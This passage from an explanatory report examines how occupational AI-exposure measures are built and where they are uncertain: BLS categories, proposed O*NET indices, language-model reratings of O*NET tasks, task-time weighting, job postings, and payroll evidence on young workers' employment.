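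These two occupations also show why the Bureau of Labor Statistics says the categories are not forecasts. It projects that employment will fall by 5 percent by 2035 for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers. The categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation, even though the Claude measure gives automation twice the weight.

The categories are also relative. If AI became able to do twice as much of every occupation's work, all the ranks and categories could stay the same. California's EDD says in *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories* that it is working to combine measures like these with its employment data to monitor the labor market. The agency could compare job trends between categories, but a stable number of "very high" occupations would not mean that exposure had stopped rising.

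The evidence was already old when the categories came out. The theoretical sources are based on AI no more capable than that of mid-2023, and most of the Copilot data are from 2024. The Claude data are the most recent, but they end nine months before publication. The Bureau adds that the usage data may overrepresent early adopters and that most of the sources leave out image and video generation.

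The employment projections come from a separate process. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, staff start from historical trends and adjust them for AI only where there is convincing evidence. But BLS slides show that staff used Felten and colleagues' scores, and later those of Eloundou and colleagues, to choose which occupations to research for possible effects of AI. Some agreement between the categories and the projections could therefore come from these shared sources.

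### A proposal for official O*NET indices

The Labor Department's O*NET program could also produce its own AI measures. In June 2026, Putka and colleagues recommended that it consider developing up to 16 indices. Unlike the Bureau's categories, these would treat automation and augmentation separately.

The proposal has four groups of four indices. One group covers whether AI has the knowledge and skills an occupation requires, and another covers AI's effect on the occupation's tasks. A third covers contextual performance, psychologists' term for behavior that supports the work but isn't part of an assigned task, such as helping a colleague. The last covers job performance as a whole. Language models would help produce the ratings, making regular updates practical.

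Putka and colleagues also want the indices to rely as little as possible on data from outside government, because those sources are not guaranteed to continue. The Bureau's categories have this weakness because their observed half depends on figures from Anthropic and Microsoft, which both sell the technology being measured and could stop publishing them at any time.

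## What do task-based data miss, and how much depends on researchers' choices?

Researchers using the same O*NET tasks and job counts can still disagree by tens of millions about how many workers are exposed to AI. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) re-rated all 18,796 O*NET occupation-task pairs under several sets of assumptions to measure how much such results depend on researchers' choices.

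### The same tasks, rated again

The raters were seven open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers kept Eloundou and colleagues' test of whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but updated the hypothetical AI system that the raters assessed. This system could browse the web, use ordinary office software and carry out multi-step plans. It had no custom links to a company's internal systems, so tasks that needed such links still counted as tool-dependent.

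Each model rated every task twice. In the first run it received only the task, its work activities and a description of the occupation. In the second it also received up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts, and six O*NET ratings of working conditions, such as how often the job requires face-to-face discussion. In this run it also had to split the task into two to five steps and base its label on the steps that take up most of the time. The researchers call this extra material and procedure the context.

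They combined the seven models' ratings either as a plain average or as a weighted average, which they call calibration, with weights chosen to match Massenkoff and McCrory's measure of Claude use as closely as possible. The index has four versions, with or without context and with or without calibration.

With half credit for tool-dependent tasks, as in β, the plain average put 69.0 million workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, the most of the four versions. Adding context lowered the count to 39.0 million, and calibration lowered it to 30.1 million, the fewest. The drop from calibration is poor evidence that fewer workers are exposed. About 92 percent of the tasks had no recorded Claude use, so the best fit put half the weight on Qwen3, the model that gave the lowest ratings.

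The credit for tool-dependent tasks, which here include those that need image capabilities, made an even larger difference. The table shows how many millions of US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5.

| Credit for tool-dependent tasks | GPT-4's 2023 ratings | New ratings with context | New ratings with context and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
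| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The GPT-4 column uses a single set of labels, so its count rises from 5.5 million to 74.1 million without any change in judgments about what AI can do. The new ratings are less sensitive because the seven models, when given the context, labeled only 12 to 24 percent of tasks tool-dependent, compared with 41 percent for GPT-4 in 2023.

The table doesn't show whether exposure has risen or fallen since 2023. One count rises from 5.5 million to 8.6 million and another falls from 36.2 million to 30.1 million, but Mouchel and colleagues changed the rubric, the models and the prompt all at once. The 36.2 million are about 28 percent of workers, compared with 19 percent in the 2023 paper. Both figures use labels from 2023, so the difference must come from which labels the researchers used and how they joined them to employment data, not from growth in AI. The job counts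 in the table are from May 2021.

Mouchel and colleagues go a little too far in describing how much credit to give tasks that AI could do only with additional software as a normative choice that no data can settle. A researcher who wants to know what AI could do by a particular date can at least look for evidence on how much of that software will exist by then. But a researcher who publishes one count without naming a date has made the choice for the reader.

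Some occupations' scores changed greatly between the 2023 ratings and the calibrated index. At half credit, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. Scores fell most for work that is physical or happens in real time with other people. The court reporters' low score is debatable, since a court could record a hearing and have software transcribe it later. The analysts' score rose because a chatbot with web access can do much of their work, such as gathering competitors' prices, without special software.

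These revisions also lower measured exposure proportionally more for low-paid workers. Average exposure fell by half among the lowest-paid fifth of workers, from 0.177 to 0.086, but by only 16% among the highest-paid fifth, from 0.498 to 0.418. A retraining program that used the calibrated index to choose occupations would therefore direct a larger share of its money to well-paid workers. Most of this proportional shift comes from calibration to Claude, whose users are disproportionately knowledge workers.

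The order of occupations is much more stable than the counts, but it also depends on how researchers score exposure. The calibrated index and the 2023 ratings have a rank correlation of 0.92 at half credit, but 0.54 if the scores include only direct exposure.

There is some evidence that the new ratings are better. Among tasks that GPT-4 rated as exposed in 2023, the 2023 scores rank a task with recorded Claude use above one without it 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than the 50 percent expected by chance. The new versions do so 64 to 67 percent of the time. However, the calibrated index rates almost a quarter of the tasks with recorded Claude use as unexposed, including critical care nurses' documentation of patients' medical histories. People may well use AI for a task when it saves them ten minutes, even if it doesn't halve the time.

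Nobody who does these jobs checked the labels. The seven models are also fairly small, so they were rating what systems larger than themselves could do. Even with identical prompts and context, their average scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* describes a similar finding by Yin, Vu and Persico that scores produced with the help of language models vary substantially with the model used. If a study uses only one model as its rater, its published scores therefore don't show this uncertainty.

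### Time, and tasks that depend on each other

Even with better labels, researchers would still have to add them up without knowing how long each task takes. Massenkoff and McCrory asked Claude to estimate those times.

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, relied instead on workers' reports to O*NET of how often they perform each task. They converted each answer into a number of occurrences a year, such as 1 for the rarest tasks, 260 for daily ones and 2,080 for hourly ones. They averaged these numbers over all the workers surveyed, counting those who never do the task as zero. A task's share is its average divided by the total for the occupation.

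By this measure, an occupation's three largest tasks take up about 31 percent of its work on average. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so equal weights would give three of them only 16 percent. An exposure score can therefore depend heavily on how a few tasks are labeled.

The shares represent working time only if every occurrence of every task in an occupation takes equally long. Suppose an analyst answers messages every hour and writes one report a day. The method gives messages eight times the weight of the report, or 89 percent of the job. But if each round of messages takes five minutes and the report takes four hours, the report accounts for 86 percent of the time spent on the two. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that they may give too little weight to long, infrequent work. Mouchel and colleagues used these shares, so their index has the same weakness.

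Researchers must also choose whether to weight by employment or wages. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that tasks exposed through software built on language models account for 42 percent of employment but 52 percent of wages. Either figure could appear in a headline as the share of "work" exposed to AI.

Even with exact data on the share of time workers spend on each task, a measure that adds up tasks would treat them as separate. Putka and colleagues point out that this can lose the connections between tasks. The invented grants coordinator, for example, can answer the board's questions because she has read the long applications. If AI summarizes them, she may save several hours of reading but need some of that time to prepare for the board meeting.

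Some of their proposed O*NET indices would address this by having language models judge an occupation from its description and full task list together. This might catch obvious dependencies, but the task statements rarely explain how one task depends on another, so the models would have to supply much of that knowledge.

An average also doesn't show how exposure is distributed within a job. Two occupations can both score 0.5, one because every task is half exposed and the other because half its tasks are fully exposed and the rest not at all. Workers in the second can shift their effort to the unexposed tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues find that this shift offsets some of the losses from AI. They also find that firms adopting AI become more productive and need more labor, so overall employment effects are modest despite strong substitution in individual tasks.

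### Work and workers outside the average

Task statements leave out some work. Putka and colleagues argue that studies may have overstated AI's ability to automate or assist with jobs by ignoring contextual performance, such as helping a colleague, on which they expect AI to have much less effect. If such behavior made up a fifth of a job and AI could not help with any of it, an exposure score of 0.5 for the listed tasks would become 0.4 for the whole job.

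This is an expectation rather than a measurement. The task lists could also make exposure look too low where the unlisted work consists of rewriting emails and tidying documents. Finding out which kind of omission is larger would require records of how people spend their working days.

AI can also create work that older task lists could not have included. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, cites research on workers who have to calibrate, troubleshoot and repair the AI systems their employers introduce. This work takes time that reduces the savings from AI, but a rating of the original task leaves that time out.

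To compare AI exposure with working conditions, Yu combined the 911 detailed occupations that had usable O*NET ratings into 786 that matched six-digit SOC codes, averaging the ratings of specialties that shared a code with equal weight. Even O*NET's most detailed categories are themselves averages over workplaces. A paralegal who writes contracts all day at one firm and a paralegal who mostly interviews witnesses at another have the same O*NET profile, and so the same exposure score.

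Workers in the same job also differ in their skills. The Minneapolis Fed's *How much of your job will AI take over* describes a model by the economists Freund and Mann in which the biggest winners are people who move into an exposed occupation. They are good at customer service and coordination, but weak information-processing skills had kept them out. The occupation's exposure score can't identify these people, some of whom don't yet work in it.

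O*NET is updated slowly, so a new rating may also rely on an outdated task description. Suppose bookkeepers used to type in invoices and now mostly check what software has read from them. If O*NET still describes the typing, a rater will credit AI with a saving that employers have already made.

Rerating the tasks more often solves only part of this, because new ratings don't correct tasks that no longer match the work people do. Many analysts still use ratings from 2023, though Mouchel and colleagues designed their index so that they can update it when new evidence about AI appears.

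### Job postings as an alternative

Job postings could help with both problems, because employers write new ones every day and describe particular positions instead of whole occupations. Postings might show, for example, that some employers now want translators to correct machine output while others still want them to translate from scratch. Putka and colleagues acknowledge these advantages. One study they review, by Mäkelä and Stephany (2025), used about 12 million US postings to examine automation and augmentation.

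Putka and colleagues object to the quality of the information in job postings. O*NET collects data by a standard procedure, but employers have no common standard for what a posting must include. Postings are partly marketing, so they may emphasize the attractive parts of a job and leave out the routine ones. They found no research from the past seven years that clearly addressed this problem, despite the growing use of postings to infer what jobs require.

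They suggest using a language model to check job postings for the features of a good job description, and would build their own indices only from postings that meet an acceptable standard. This would remove the postings with the least detail, but a detailed posting can still be inaccurate. The filter could also favor large employers with human resources departments, which would make the remaining postings less representative.

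Postings are also an imperfect way to track AI's effects because AI can change the postings themselves. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites evidence that generative AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs that they have less intention of filling. Postings are therefore most useful as a supplement to O*NET, to show where a profile is out of date or covers several different jobs, and less suitable as a replacement for its task lists.

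### Exposure scores and employment

None of these data show whether AI has changed the number of jobs, so researchers looking for such effects have to join exposure measures to employment records. The OEWS estimates for May 2025 allow a simple comparison. According to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*, employment in 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had named as exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent in a year, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. The 18 occupations account for about 10 million jobs.

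This is weak evidence of an effect of AI. Successive OEWS estimates share survey panels, which blurs the change between them. The result also depends heavily on medical secretaries and assistants, whose numbers are growing with the health sector. Without them, the group shrank by 1.6 percent. If growth in health care can shift the total that much, other forces unrelated to AI could lower it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics said in 2024 that the list was not "exhaustive or definitive" and consisted of examples where it was reasonable to expect an effect.

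Comparing May 2025 with May 2022, before ChatGPT's release, avoids the shared panels but includes answers that employers gave during the pandemic. Among the 18 occupations, credit authorizers, checkers and clerks fell the most over those three years, by 26.2 percent. Broadcast announcers and radio disc jockeys followed, falling by 20.8 percent, though radio's troubles began long before chatbots.

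OEWS also doesn't break employment down by age. If firms kept their experienced staff but hired fewer beginners, an occupation's total employment might hardly change. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors therefore used monthly payroll records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. Their main sample follows 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records include each worker's age and job title, and the titles can be matched to SOC codes and then to exposure scores. National household surveys also collect age and occupation, but they have too few respondents to precisely track a group as narrow as young workers in exposed jobs.

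Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided occupations into five groups by GPT-4's β ratings. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

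The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring. Workers didn't leave exposed jobs more often than other jobs. The declines were concentrated in occupations where Claude use mostly automates tasks. The main analysis only ranks occupations by exposure, so it should depend less on how much credit tool-dependent tasks get than a count of exposed workers does. The pattern also held with other exposure measures and without technology firms or computer occupations.

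Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Equitable Growth notes that the February 2026 version of the paper linked declines before 2024 to wider economic conditions rather than AI. The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and its gap is larger than the one in national surveys.

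Education is the hardest factor to interpret. In a related analysis using firms observed since 2018, young workers' employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the gap to about 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work left a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. Graduates may have faced a poor job market for reasons unrelated to AI. Alternatively, AI may be best at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

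The researchers' main argument against a purely economic explanation is timing. The exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others by November 2022, and the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. This makes it more plausible that AI played a role, but it doesn't show how much of the 19 percent is due to AI.

Education also separates occupations with similar exposure in the government's employment projections. Horrigan and Vasilauskas scored O*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities for exposure and divided occupations into four groups. The Upjohn Institute's *Horrigan returns to BLS to present AI and future of work research* (2026) gives the projected changes from 2024 to 2034 for the most exposed group:

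| Education typically required for entry | Projected change in employment |
|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or higher | +7.2 percent |
| Some college or an associate's degree | −4.2 percent |
| High school diploma or less | −3.6 percent |

The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work*, which used an earlier set of projections, gives examples of the same divide. Accountants and information security analysts were expected to grow in number, while payroll clerks and customer service representatives were expected to decline. These are government projections, and exposure scores had some influence on them, so they can't confirm that the scores predict anything. The projections also appear to conflict with the payroll evidence, in which the young workers who lost ground were often in occupations that employ many graduates. Both can be right if employers in those occupations add experienced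 staff while hiring fewer beginners, which a projection for the whole occupation would not show.
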